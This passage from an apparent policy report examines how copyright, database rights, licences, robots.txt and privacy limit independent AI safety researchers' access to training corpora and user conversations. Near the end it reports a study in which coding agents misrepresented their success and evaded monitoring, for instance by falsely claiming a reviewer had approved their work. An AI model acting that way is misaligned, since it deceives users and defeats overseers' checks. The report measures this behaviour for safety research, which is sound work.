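A team that copies web pages to rebuild part of a training corpus is in a similar position to a biologist who uses a patented method. Both can get what they need without asking, and the main risk is that an owner objects later. In biomedicine, owners seldom objected and the work mostly went ahead. Researchers who use a corpus privately may also be left alone. Those who publish it so that others can check their results are more likely to be noticed, and their position may be closer to that of Myriad's rivals, who sold tests, than to that of a biologist working in a laboratory.

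Obtaining the weights of a closed model is more like obtaining the mouse, because the team cannot start until the company agrees. In some ways the team is worse off than the biologist. A patent has to describe the invention, so a determined laboratory can sometimes make its own version, but a company that keeps its weights secret publishes no such description. Biologists can also get materials informally from colleagues, which a university team can't do with a closed model. Lei and colleagues found that only 21% of the tools their respondents gave to other academics went out under a formal agreement.

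Substitutes are also less useful in AI safety research than in biology. Biologists who could not get a tool sometimes found an equivalent one. An open-weight model may be good enough to study how language models in general store dangerous knowledge, but, as with OLMo, the findings may not apply to a particular company's product.

Biologists' reasons for refusing to share materials apply only partly to AI. They often refused because supplying a material took time and money. Copying model weights takes far less of both than breeding mice, although setting up secure access takes real work. Competition and commercial interest probably matter more in AI, where the holder is usually a company with a product to protect. Academic biologists also have a reason to share, since they may soon need something from the same colleague. An AI company rarely needs anything comparable from the people who want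 to test its model.

Safety research also tends to examine the product the company sells, which makes it more like diagnostic testing than basic biology. This suggests that developers will tolerate it less readily than drug companies tolerated academics who used their patented methods. Unlike the BRCA laboratories, a safety team doesn't usually compete for the company's customers, but a bad result could still drive some customers away.

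DuPont relaxed its terms after years of pressure from scientists and an agreement with an agency that could negotiate for a large share of American biologists at once. No funder of independent AI safety research is in a comparable position. Celera's restrictions lasted two years at most, but they left a gap in knowledge that was still there years later. Delays matter even more in AI safety research. Universities typically took four months to send a mouse under an agreement, which was a nuisance, but the mouse was just as useful when it arrived. A safety team that waits four months for access may find that the company has already replaced the model.

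## Copyright and database rights over training corpora

Researchers who audit a training corpus have to collect the material, sometimes by getting past a technical lock, and copy it into a searchable form. They then analyse the copy, keep it so that others can check the results, and ideally share it. Copyright does not restrict the analysis itself, but the researchers need a legal exception for the copying. A university team can usually find one in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, though it has much more trouble sharing what it copied.

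No copyright exception obliges a developer to hand over its corpus.

### Fair use in the United States

Courts decide fair use case by case, considering the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of the work the user took, and the effect on its market. Much depends on whether the use is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

Appeals courts have accepted very large-scale copying for search and analysis. In 2009, one court allowed the company behind the plagiarism checker Turnitin to store students' essays in full and compare new essays with them. In 2014, another court allowed HathiTrust, a group of university libraries, to make millions of scanned books searchable, and in 2015 it allowed Google to do the same and show short extracts. Google was a commercial company and copied entire books, but people could not use its service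 to read the books instead of buying them. The university team's private index of documents, built to trace a model's knowledge of biology, would serve a similar purpose. If the team published the full documents, it would lose most of this argument.

Commercial training is far more contested. Over 70 copyright cases about AI had reportedly begun in US courts by March 2026, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Two federal judges in California gave the first rulings on generative AI in June 2025, and both favoured the companies on training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge found that training on books and scanning books Anthropic had bought were fair use, but that keeping millions of pirated books in a permanent library was not. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the other judge ruled for Meta because the authors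 had offered too little evidence of harm. But he thought such training would often be illegal because a model can flood the market with works that compete with the originals, a theory lawyers call market dilution.

The first appeals ruling on AI training went against the AI company. ROSS Intelligence built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos and took many of the questions in them from Westlaw's headnotes, editors' short summaries of points of law. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and found that the use was not fair, because ROSS wanted to compete directly and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. ROSS's tool only returned passages from existing court opinions, so the ruling does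 not settle whether training generative AI is fair use. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect the court's reasoning to be tested in generative AI cases almost immediately. The ruling should worry safety researchers less, because a team that searched the same headnotes to find out why a chatbot gives bad legal advice would not take customers from Westlaw.

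The largest pending case combines a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those of the New York Times and the Authors Guild. In September 2026 the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan to decide the fair-use question without a trial, and in November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The Justice Department has sided with OpenAI (Giella, 2026, *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*). The fair-use question remained unsettled in late November.

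A ruling for the publishers would not automatically make research copying unlawful, but its reasoning could. Authors Alliance, an authors' group, is worried about reasoning based on market dilution. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, quotes its warning that a legal rule "does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it." The warning is fair for copyright in general, but an auditor's index does not produce novels or news stories, so it can hardly dilute the market for them.

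The dispute over licensing poses a greater risk to researchers. The law professor Sag (2026) argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that nobody could license content at the scale of the internet. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, maintains that a robust market for training licences already exists. If rights holders also begin to sell licences for analysis, a researcher who copies without one may appear to be depriving them of a fee.

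The two briefs also disagree about pirated sources. The Copyright Alliance wants knowing use of pirated material to weigh heavily against fair use. Sag treats the source as one part of the effect on the market, not a separate wrong. This matters to auditors because they cannot examine a corpus of pirated books without copying them. Auditors would have a much better reason for copying than a developer would, but *Bartz* offers little support for keeping the copies.

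### Locked books and films

Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions from section 1201, the US ban on breaking technical locks such as the encryption on an e-book. Two of these exemptions allow text and data mining, one for films and one for electronically distributed texts.

To use the DMCA exemptions, a researcher must belong to a non-profit university or college, or be a student or staff member working under someone who does. The purpose must be scholarly research or teaching, and the institution must have obtained its copies lawfully and keep them secure. In 2024 the Librarian of Congress made clear that researchers may read and annotate the works as well as run programs over them. Universities must now also answer a trade association's questions about security if the association reasonably believes that works it represents are in the collection. Authors Alliance's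 *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking* adds that nobody has reported a security breach at a collection built under the exemptions.

The 2024 rules also let a university open its collection to researchers from other non-profit universities for new projects, through a secure connection and with verified accounts, but the university may not send them a copy. Previously, outsiders could use a collection only if they were working on the same project as the people who had built it. Remote access is a reasonable compromise for an audit. A second team can repeat the first team's search on the same files, though the second team has to trust that the host has not changed them.

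Many independent safety researchers do not qualify because they work outside universities, for example at a non-profit laboratory such as Ai2 or a government institute. The exemption for texts does not cover compilations that a supplier already licenses for mining, so a team cannot use it to break into a commercial training dataset. The Copyright Office accepted that researchers may use AI tools to analyse a collection but did not consider whether they may train a generative model on it, so it is unclear whether a team may retrain a model with the suspect documents removed.

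The exemptions are also temporary. In August 2026, *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, from Authors Alliance and Library Copyright Alliance, asked for the text exemption to continue from October 2027 to October 2030. It names researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and Chicago among those relying on it, and argues that commercial mining products still lack much of what researchers need. A safety project that takes longer than three years cannot be sure that its legal basis will last.

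### Mining exceptions in the European Union

Article 3 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, one of its two exceptions for text and data mining, lets research organisations, libraries, archives and museums copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Lawful access includes subscriptions and pages that anyone can read online. According to the academies' federation ALLEA (2026), the principle is that researchers who may read a work should be able to analyse it by computer without asking for further permission. Copyright owners cannot opt out of Article 3 or override it by contract. Researchers may keep their copies, with suitable security, to verify their results.

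Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies and journalists, and allows mining for any purpose. But owners can opt out, using a machine-readable notice for online works, and users may keep copies only as long as the mining requires. A safety company that audits models for profit would therefore have to exclude every site that has opted out, even if the developer copied those sites before they opted out.

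It is not always clear which of the two articles applies. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Mission without definition no more* notes that EU legislation offers little formal definition of scientific research. A university department that publishes its findings qualifies for Article 3, but a non-profit evaluator that mostly writes confidential reports may not. An organisation also loses the Article 3 exception if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results, so an evaluator that lacks independence can lose its legal protection as well as its credibility. The directive's preamble lets a research organisation keep the exception within a public-private partnership, though the company does not gain rights of its own. This is more permissive than Wyber (2026) suggests in *Innovation Act, Industrial Access Charter, ERA Act*, which complains that EU law excludes research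 with commercial partners altogether.

The best-known test of these rules concerns LAION, a German non-profit that published LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to online images with their captions. To build it, LAION downloaded the images, checked with software that each matched its caption, and published only the links and text. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued over one of his pictures. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled that the research exception covered the download. It held that assembling a dataset can count as research even before anyone has studied it, and that LAION's purpose was non-commercial because it gave the list away, although companies used it too. A Hamburg appeals court upheld the result in December 2025 and found that the general exception also applied. The website that hosted the picture had banned automated downloading in its terms of use, but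 the court did not consider that wording machine-readable in 2021.

These rulings help anyone who needs to rebuild part of a corpus from the web. They do not settle whether a team may share the copies, because LAION shared only links.

Both mining exceptions also apply to the European database right, which the EU Court of Justice has narrowed. In 2004 the court ruled that only investment in gathering and checking existing data counts, not investment in creating it. In 2021 it added that extraction infringes the right only if it threatens the maker's chance to recover the investment, which an audit seldom does. Only makers based in the EU hold the right, so it does not protect a web archive compiled by an American non-profit. The right matters more for curated collections, such as a European publisher's database of chemical reactions, which a team studying dangerous knowledge might well want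 to use.

By March 2026 a national court had asked the Court of Justice to interpret the mining exceptions, but the UK government judged in its report that several aspects remained unclear. The European Commission then consulted on AI and on copyright in scientific research until 3 November 2026 (announced in the European Commission's *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis*). In its reply, *Key Issues* (2026), the open-licensing non-profit Creative Commons asks for Article 3 to include a right to share mined research datasets with the public, so that others can reproduce the work. The Commission has not proposed such a right.

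Article 3 currently allows copying but does not cover sharing. Some countries allow limited sharing under older rules on research. German law, for example, lets a team share its copies with a defined group for joint research and with individual outsiders who check the quality of the work. That would permit sharing for peer review or a joint audit, but not the release of a public dataset.

### The United Kingdom's limit on sharing

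Section 29A of the UK's copyright act allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis if the only purpose is non-commercial research. Unlike Article 3, it does not require the researcher to belong to an institution, so an independent researcher can rely on it. However, passing a copy to anyone else without the owner's permission infringes copyright, and so does using it for another purpose. A London team could therefore search a corpus it had collected and publish statistics about it, but could not send the files to a colleague in Berlin who wanted to check them. Section 29A also doesn't cover the UK's database right, which has its own, narrower research exception.

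The government had planned a broad data mining exception that rights holders could opt out of. Most of the 11,520 responses to its consultation came from rights holders and the creative industries, and most respondents rejected the plan. In its March 2026 report, the government dropped the plan as its preferred option and said it would not change the law until it has better evidence. The plan mainly concerned AI developers, so dropping it does not change the legal position of independent research.

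| Act | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect and copy | Probably fair use for private research | Yes for research organisations; others must respect opt-outs | Yes, for non-commercial research |
| Unlock | University researchers only, on conditions | Researchers may not break the lock; countries must ensure that owners provide access | Researchers may not break the lock but can complain to the government |
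| Analyse | Free once the copy is lawful | Free once the copy is lawful | Free once the copy is lawful |
| Keep | Probably, if secure | Yes for research organisations; others only while mining | Yes, for the same purpose |
| Share | Short extracts probably; whole works are risky | Not under Article 3; some countries allow limited sharing | Not without the owner's permission |

The rules may deter more research than they forbid. EIFL's *A new ERA for research in Europe?* cites a 2024 European Commission study in which 80% of the researchers surveyed had problems getting access to copyrighted material, 20% had refrained from mining and 15% had avoided sharing knowledge. The survey covered researchers in general, and their reasons may have included cost and missing subscriptions. Still, 20% is a large share to refrain from something the directive expressly allows. American biologists, by contrast,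 mostly ignored patents that did restrict their work. Mining usually takes place on a university's computers and through its library's subscriptions, so librarians and lawyers have more chances to object to it.

### Two open datasets

The two best-known withdrawals of training data both involved corpora that outsiders could inspect. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse. Thiel picked out suspicious links using LAION's published estimates of how likely each image was to be unsafe, then had a matching service compare the images' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images. He found more than 3,200 suspected cases, and outside checks confirmed about 1,000 of them. Developers had already trained popular image generators on parts of the dataset.

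LAION withdrew the list, then released a cleaned version in August 2024 with 2,236 links removed. An outsider could not have run this search on a company's private image collection, so the lack of similar reports about closed models is not evidence that their data are clean. Openness also created a serious risk, because offenders could have used the public list to find the images. Researchers studying LAION-5B for other reasons had no official copy for the eight months before the cleaned version came out.

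Books3 contained the text of nearly 200,000 books from a pirate site. The non-profit research group EleutherAI included it in the Pile, a public dataset that the group later used to train its Pythia models. Pythia is especially useful for safety research because anyone can see which data the models learned from and in what order. In 2023 a Danish rights holders' group, the Rights Alliance, persuaded the main host to remove Books3. By then, a journalist at *The Atlantic* had used the file to identify most of the books, and authors could soon search for their names.

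Researchers can still download the Pythia weights, but they no longer have a lawful public source for all of the training data. A team that wants to check an earlier result about memorised books must either find an old copy, which it may not have a legal right to use, or leave the books out and accept that its results may differ. Neither option exactly repeats the original work. As with patents in biology, publication drew much more attention than private use.

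### Why developers hide their sources

An author who sues over AI training first has to show that the developer used her work. The law professor Matulionyte points out in *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency* that this is especially difficult when the developer keeps its data secret. Meta's February 2023 paper on its first LLaMA model named Books3 as a source of training data, and authors who sued in July relied on that admission. The Llama 2 paper, which appeared later in July, described the training data only in general terms. Meta must have written most of that paper before the suit, so the suit probably did not cause the change, but the company's lawyers may have expected to be sued.

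Such secrecy also blocks researchers whose own copying would be lawful. Fair use and Article 3 let a team copy the web pages a model was trained on, but they are of little use if the team cannot find out which pages those were.

Even a developer with a strong defence has reason to keep quiet, because a lawsuit can ruin a small company long before a court rules. Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in 2020, and ROSS shut its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the case (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026). The appeals court ruled against ROSS five years later, but even a win would have come too late to prevent the shutdown.

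An incentive to keep datasets secret does not prove that companies do so for that reason. Matulionyte writes that they do it "most likely to avoid scrutiny", but this is her inference, and the scrutiny could come from journalists or regulators as well as copyright owners. Internal Meta messages made public in the authors' lawsuit are better evidence because they show managers discussing the use of LibGen, a pirate library, and proposing that the company not disclose it. This evidence is direct, but it covers only one company and one very compromising source.

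Companies usually cite competition as their reason for keeping training data secret, as Mistral did. OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it withheld details of GPT-4's training data in March 2023, months before the Authors Guild and the New York Times sued. A company that feared lawsuits would be unlikely to say so, and could easily cite competition instead. Nvidia's conduct is stronger evidence that competition matters. Authors sued it over Books3 in 2024, and it has since published large parts of the data behind its Nemotron models. Nvidia earns most of its money from chips and benefits when other companies train models, so it has less to lose by helping rivals. However, it could choose what to publish, and a company is unlikely to release the parts that would interest a plaintiff.

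Developers' legal and competitive motives for secrecy probably protect different information. Book titles and website names are useful to plaintiffs, while the proportions of the data mixture and the filtering methods are useful to competitors. The university team needs the text itself, which would reveal much of both. Legal immunity might therefore lead developers to name more of their sources without opening the corpus to a search. If Judge Stein rules that OpenAI's training was fair use, and the ruling survives an appeal, the motives will be easier to tell apart, because developers that still refuse to name their sources must have a reason other than copyright liability.

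### Laws that require disclosure

Legislators have begun to require developers to describe their training data. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training content, though they have until August 2027 to do so for models released earlier. The Commission's template asks them to name the large public datasets they used and to list the top 10% of web domains by amount of material taken, or fewer for small companies. They may describe licensed and private data in much more general terms.

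Such a list gives the university team a place to start. It might show that the developer copied an archive of virology papers, but it would not show which papers survived the filters or whether the model learned anything dangerous from them. The list would be even less useful for finding a leaked safety test. People often post test questions on large code-sharing sites, which supply so much training text that nearly every developer's list probably includes them.

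California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to provide a high-level summary of the datasets behind their generative AI systems. They must describe their sources, the approximate number of data points and how they cleaned the data, and say whether the data include copyrighted or personal material. They can comply without naming individual documents. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, nevertheless sued in December 2025 to block the law, arguing that it would destroy trade secrets and force the company to speak. The suit is consistent with companies keeping their data secret for commercial reasons, but a company that wanted to hide infringing sources would have made the same arguments.

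On the scale from Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, both laws provide roughly the lowest level of disclosure, with a few details from the next level. Neither gives the team the controlled querying it needs. Matulionyte finds that publishing whole datasets would raise problems with privacy, trade secrets and cost, and that summaries have their own problems with effectiveness and cost. Her main concern is copyright. A list of domains may be enough for a copyright owner who only wants to know whether a developer copied her website, but a safety auditor usually needs to know much more.

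The TRAIN Act, a bill before the US Congress, would go further by letting copyright holders see training records to find out whether a developer had used their work. It would not give safety researchers the same right. But the people who write a safety test normally own the copyright in its questions, so they could use the law to find out whether a developer had trained on them. The university team would then have an answer about the leaked test, but it would still need the developer's consent to answer its question about dangerous biology.

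## Contracts and licences attached to data

University libraries rent most of their electronic journals and books, and publishers can forbid uses in the licence that copyright law would allow. Public datasets also carry licences, and most large websites have terms of use. A researcher with a good fair-use argument may therefore still face dozens of private agreements, each worded differently.

### How a library licence overrides fair use

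Suppose the university team suspects that the chat model learned its virology from journal articles. To check, it wants to load 50,000 articles from its library's subscriptions into a private index and look for matches with the model's answers. In the United States this would probably be fair use. But the library got the articles under a licence that covers everyone who reads them through the university, including the team, which did not negotiate the licence and may never have read it. If the licence forbids mining, the publisher can sue the university for breach of contract, and fair use is generally no defence to that. The publisher may also cut off access for the whole campus, which probably worries librarians more.

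*Restricting Innovation* (Samberg and Hansen, 2024) examines a clause that a commercial publisher had recently proposed. The clause would bar scholars from using the publisher's content to train or improve any AI tool available to people outside their university. They could put limited portions of the content into another party's AI tool, but only for research, in a closed environment, and without training the tool on it.

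The team could probably run a downloaded open-weight model over a few hundred articles to flag dangerous passages, but could not fine-tune the model on them. If it trained its own model on the articles to test whether they give a model the dangerous knowledge, it could not release that model for others to check. Samberg and Hansen give a real example from 2023, when chemists trained an open-source program to extract the properties of certain porous materials from papers and published the results as a database. Neither the program nor the database contains the papers, but the clause would have barred the chemists from training or releasing the program.

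Publishers reply that they already offer research licences and that unrestricted mining would harm their market. Both points have some merit. Elsevier lets researchers at subscribing universities mine its articles through an API for non-commercial purposes. Wiley and Taylor & Francis have sold AI companies the right to train on their content, and a free model trained on a university's subscriptions could undercut such sales. A private index would not undercut them, and a public database of chemical properties might save some readers a subscription, but only by giving them facts, which copyright does not protect. The clause is too broad because it restricts AI tools in general, whether or not they could replace the articles. Samberg and Hansen suggest that some publishers may want to sell universities their own AI tools, though they admit that this is speculation.

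Lawenda (2026) notes in *Who sets the consent signal?* that European law stops contracts from overriding Article 3, the data-mining exception for research organisations, but not Article 4, the general exception. A commercial auditor therefore has to keep to the contract it signed. In Britain, section 29A also voids contract terms that would stop non-commercial analysis. These rules protect the copying needed for analysis, but it is less clear that they would stop a publisher from forbidding the release of a trained model. Creative Commons wants the EU to adopt a broader research exception that neither contracts nor technical locks could override.

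American libraries have to negotiate for rights that European law guarantees. Samberg and Hansen say it helps to point out that publishers already accept the same terms in Europe, and to have strong backing from the university. Small colleges with little to spend presumably get fewer of these rights.

Even where the law voids a restriction, researchers may not get the files. Ong's *Beyond the Exception* summarises a 2025 Authors Alliance study of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore. Singapore's exception covers both commercial and non-commercial mining and limits the use of contracts to override it, but publishers can weaken it with licences governed by foreign law, and universities may lack the bargaining power to resist. In Britain, universities are unsure what counts as non-commercial. Interviewees said that whether a project went ahead depended more often on doubts about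 contracts and technical locks than on doubts about the analysis itself. The study rests on six interviews, two per country, with people such as librarians, university lawyers and publishing professionals, so it can show how projects are held up but is too small to show how often this happens.

The US government has acted only on digital locks. In October 2026 the Register of Copyrights announced plans to recommend renewing all existing exemptions from section 1201 until October 2030, except one concerning medical devices, according to the US Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Both mining exemptions should therefore survive. The Association of Research Libraries reported the news under a headline that included "Acknowledges License Limitations", but an exemption does not release a university from a contract.

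A growing market in mining licences could weaken researchers' fair-use defence and threaten the exemptions. Authors Alliance observed in 2024 that the Register had given considerable weight to the lack of such a market.

### How licences accumulate in a dataset

AI developers often build datasets out of other datasets, and each source can come with its own terms. Some licences forbid commercial use, and some have a share-alike term, which requires anyone who publishes an adapted version to use the same licence. Datasets written partly by chatbots raise another problem, because AI companies commonly forbid customers to use a model's output to build a competing model.

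Two share-alike licences can be impossible to obey together. Suppose the university team writes a new safety test in which each question adapts material from two sets of biology questions. The first set has a Creative Commons licence called BY-SA, which allows commercial use, and the second has BY-NC-SA, which forbids it. Each licence requires adaptations to carry that same licence, so the team would have to both allow others to sell the new test and forbid them to.

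The team can avoid the conflict by keeping the test private, since share-alike terms apply only to what it shares, or by publishing the two sets separately. It could also ask either owner for special permission, and would need it from only one of them. But if the first set came from Wikipedia, thousands of volunteers would hold the copyright, so the team could realistically ask only the owner of the second.

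A library's contract can take away rights that the user already has, but a public licence such as Creative Commons only grants permission. If fair use or a mining exception covers the team's private copying, the team does not need the licence and can ignore its conditions. The conditions matter mainly when the team publishes. Similarly, a ban on using a chatbot's output binds the customer who accepted it, but usually not a stranger who later downloads the text.

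It is often unclear which terms apply to a dataset. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of AI researchers, audited 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular collections used for fine-tuning (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *The Data Provenance Initiative*). GitHub and Hugging Face, the main hosting sites, listed no licence for more than 70% of them. Where Hugging Face did list a licence, 66% of the labels the group checked put the dataset in the wrong category of permitted use, often one more permissive than its author had chosen.

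The group traced datasets back to their papers and original pages, which cut the share with no known licence from 72% to 30%. Much of the missing information therefore existed, but people had lost it when repackaging the data. The remaining 30% are harder to deal with, because a missing licence means that the owner has given no permission. The audit may understate the confusion, since it took dataset creators' licences at face value, and someone who scraped text from a forum may have no right to license it.

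Later audits found similar problems on a much larger scale. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face named their training datasets in the site's data fields. Of the permissively licensed datasets it examined in detail, only 2.3% came with the full licence text and required notices. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that developers dropped restrictive terms 35.5% of the time when they built a model into an application.

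Some of these apparent violations may be lawful, because courts have not settled whether a model counts as an adaptation of its training data. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) treats a model with a permissive licence as incompatible with share-alike training data, and it warns rights holders that a restrictive licence "is not enforcement". Developers seem to disregard dataset licences much as American biologists disregarded patents, but a university lawyer who reads the terms before a public release may take them more seriously.

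### Website terms and robots.txt

Website owners use two documents to state how they want their pages collected and used. Terms of service are written for people and can distinguish between purposes, for instance by allowing academic but not commercial use. A file called robots.txt is written for crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically. It traditionally lists crawlers by name and the pages each should avoid, but compliance is voluntary.

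*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), the Data Provenance Initiative's second large study, used archived pages from 2016 to April 2024 to examine about 14,000 web domains behind three public training corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. The sample combined the largest sources of text with 10,000 domains chosen at random. In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in the corpora came from sites that fully barred at least one of the AI or archive crawlers the group tracked. By April 2024 the figure was 5 to 7%. For the largest sources, it rose within a year from under 3% to between 20 and 33%.

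These figures include sites that barred only OpenAI's crawler, so part of the restricted third of the best text might still have been open to others, such as a university crawler with a different name. A rule added in 2024 also does not remove pages from a corpus collected in 2019, so it mainly affects teams that try to rebuild or update one.

Sites' terms of service often did not match their robots.txt files. Among C4's largest sources, 35.1% of the text came from sites whose terms opposed crawling but whose robots.txt had no matching restriction, and 20.3% came from sites with a restrictive robots.txt but no terms of service. About half of the text in the three corpora came from sites with restrictive terms. Those terms are contracts, but US courts often decline to enforce them against visitors who never noticed them. In 2024 a federal judge in California also rejected an attempt by X,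 formerly Twitter, to use its terms to stop Bright Data from copying public posts, because X's users owned the posts and copyright law did not give X control over copying them.

The share of reputable news sites barring at least one AI crawler continued to rise, from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025, according to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025). Only 9.1% of misinformation sites barred any. Restrictions remain unusual on the wider web. Lawenda checked 3.4 million sites in five countries in October 2026 and found that between 0.7% (Germany) and 3.8% (the Czech Republic) opted out of AI training. The rate was 3.6 to 13 times higher among popular sites than among the rest, which helps explain why studies of major sources report much larger numbers.

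### Why academics get caught

Robots.txt sets rules for named crawlers, not for particular uses of the data, so a site owner who objects only to commercial training has had no good way to say so there. Some owners therefore block every crawler. Others block the non-profit archive Common Crawl because AI companies train on its copies of the web. Researchers use the same copies, and more than 10,000 research articles reportedly cite the archive. Longpre and colleagues also found that sites whose terms allowed non-commercial use often had a robots.txt that blocked academic crawlers.

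Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so a researcher who relies on it is bound in practice by every site's refusal to be crawled, even in countries where the law would let a university copy the pages itself. In a random sample of Slovak sites, Lawenda found that lists drawn from Common Crawl missed about a third of the opt-outs, because sites that refuse its crawler rarely appear in it. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues report that 40 to 50% of reputable news sites barred Common Crawl, compared with fewer than 5% of misinformation sites. A safety team using Common Crawl to study where a model gets its false claims could therefore easily draw the wrong conclusion.

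Large companies can seek licences for data that websites bar crawlers from collecting. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found news outlets that barred all the popular AI crawlers except a crawler whose owner had a licensing deal. Longpre told BetaKit, in *Academics, nonprofits caught in middle of data consent fight*, that the biggest developers could probably afford to license much of the best data, while small companies, archives, academics and non-profits would suffer most.

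Some site owners have a good reason to block all crawlers. Even Noble (2026), who defends open crawling in *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF*, accepts that AI bots can slow a site or take it offline. Crawlers run by academics add to the load too.

Content Signals, a newer kind of notice that the internet company Cloudflare introduced in 2025, may help with the rest by letting a site allow search while refusing AI training. A team that respected the refusal could still search a corpus but could not retrain a model on it.

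### How many owners really decide

Of everything a safety team has to deal with, dataset licences and website terms best fit the anticommons, because the risk of a blocking term grows with the number of sources. The Flan Collection, one of the collections that Mahari and colleagues audited, contains 450 datasets. If only one dataset in 100 had a term that ruled out the planned use, and such terms were scattered at random, the chance that the collection had none would be about 1%. The team could drop those datasets, but not if it was auditing a model already trained on the whole collection.

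However, there are fewer separate decisions to opt out than there are owners. In Lawenda's data, 78% of Czech opt-outs came from a single template belonging to Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops. Shoptet appears to have added the opt-out to its customers' sites by default in August or September 2026. Without that template's opt-outs, the Czech rate would fall from 3.8% to 0.8%. A research group could ask Shoptet to add an option for research instead of writing to thousands of shopkeepers, most of whom have probably never seen the setting.

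Merging the owners would help in a similar way. Libraries already negotiate in groups. Ong recommends that they press for a short standard addendum that permits automated analysis, provides a practical way to get the files and lets researchers share results such as word counts. However, a project that needs only one publisher's journals faces a single gatekeeper. The virology project would probably need several publishers, any of which could leave a gap in the index.

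Immunity from suit would have to cover contract claims as well as copyright, and even then a publisher could still close the university's account.

A private team can often leave out a difficult source or rely on an exception, but an organisation that publishes a whole corpus, as Ai2 does, has to deal publicly with all the rights holders at once. Fragmented rights therefore most affect the open datasets that researchers use when a company refuses to show them its own.

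## Personal data, test questions and evaluation records

Researchers need evaluation data because even a complete training corpus would not show how the finished model treats its users or what the developer found when testing it. The people who hold evaluation data seldom cite copyright when they refuse to share it. Companies withhold conversations to protect users' privacy, test writers hide their questions so that models cannot train on them, and developers treat their test records as confidential. Any of these reasons can be sincere, but each also gives a company an acceptable excuse to refuse a researcher it would rather avoid.

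### Conversations with real users

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also reported that an updated model gave far fewer bad answers in such cases. Outsiders could not check either claim because only OpenAI had the conversations.

Researchers mostly use public collections instead. Ai2's WildChat contains a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting Ai2 record and publish what they typed. LMSYS-Chat-1M is about as large and comes mainly from a website where visitors compare chatbots. The people in these collections agreed to take part, but people are less likely to discuss a suicide plan in a conversation they know strangers may read.

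Public data can still support useful safety work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 sessions in which AI agents wrote software for real users. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and from staff at Transluce, the non-profit laboratory that ran the study. In about 2% of sessions an agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2% an agent evaded monitoring, for example by falsely claiming that a reviewing agent had approved its work.

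A sample of 8,600 sessions is large enough to study behaviour that occurs once in 50 sessions, but it would contain no examples of a failure that occurs once in 100,000 about 92% of the time. A million conversations would contain about ten such failures, and 20 million would contain about 200, which is enough to compare different kinds of users or versions of a model.

### How the New York Times got 20 million chats

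The New York Times and other news publishers obtained a sample of 20 million user conversations from OpenAI by suing it for copyright infringement. OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers, but on 7 November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When chats become evidence* (2026), she reasoned that even chats unrelated to the publishers' articles could be relevant to OpenAI's fair-use defence. She considered users' privacy sufficiently protected because the sample was tiny compared with the tens of billions of chats OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details before producing it, and a protective order limited what the publishers could do with it.

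OpenAI (2025) argued in its objection that the publishers had conceded that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with their claims of infringing output, which would leave at most 2,000 relevant chats of the 20 million. Judge Wang refused to reconsider. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that, in her view, OpenAI had not shown how the release would endanger users' privacy despite the safeguards. In January 2026 Judge Stein upheld her orders, writing that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the chats (quoted in MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026).

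A safety researcher could not have obtained the same file. American courts can make a party to a lawsuit give its opponent relevant evidence, but a researcher who wants to know how often ChatGPT mishandles a crisis has no lawsuit through which to compel OpenAI. The publishers can't share the chats either, because the protective order limits their use to the case.

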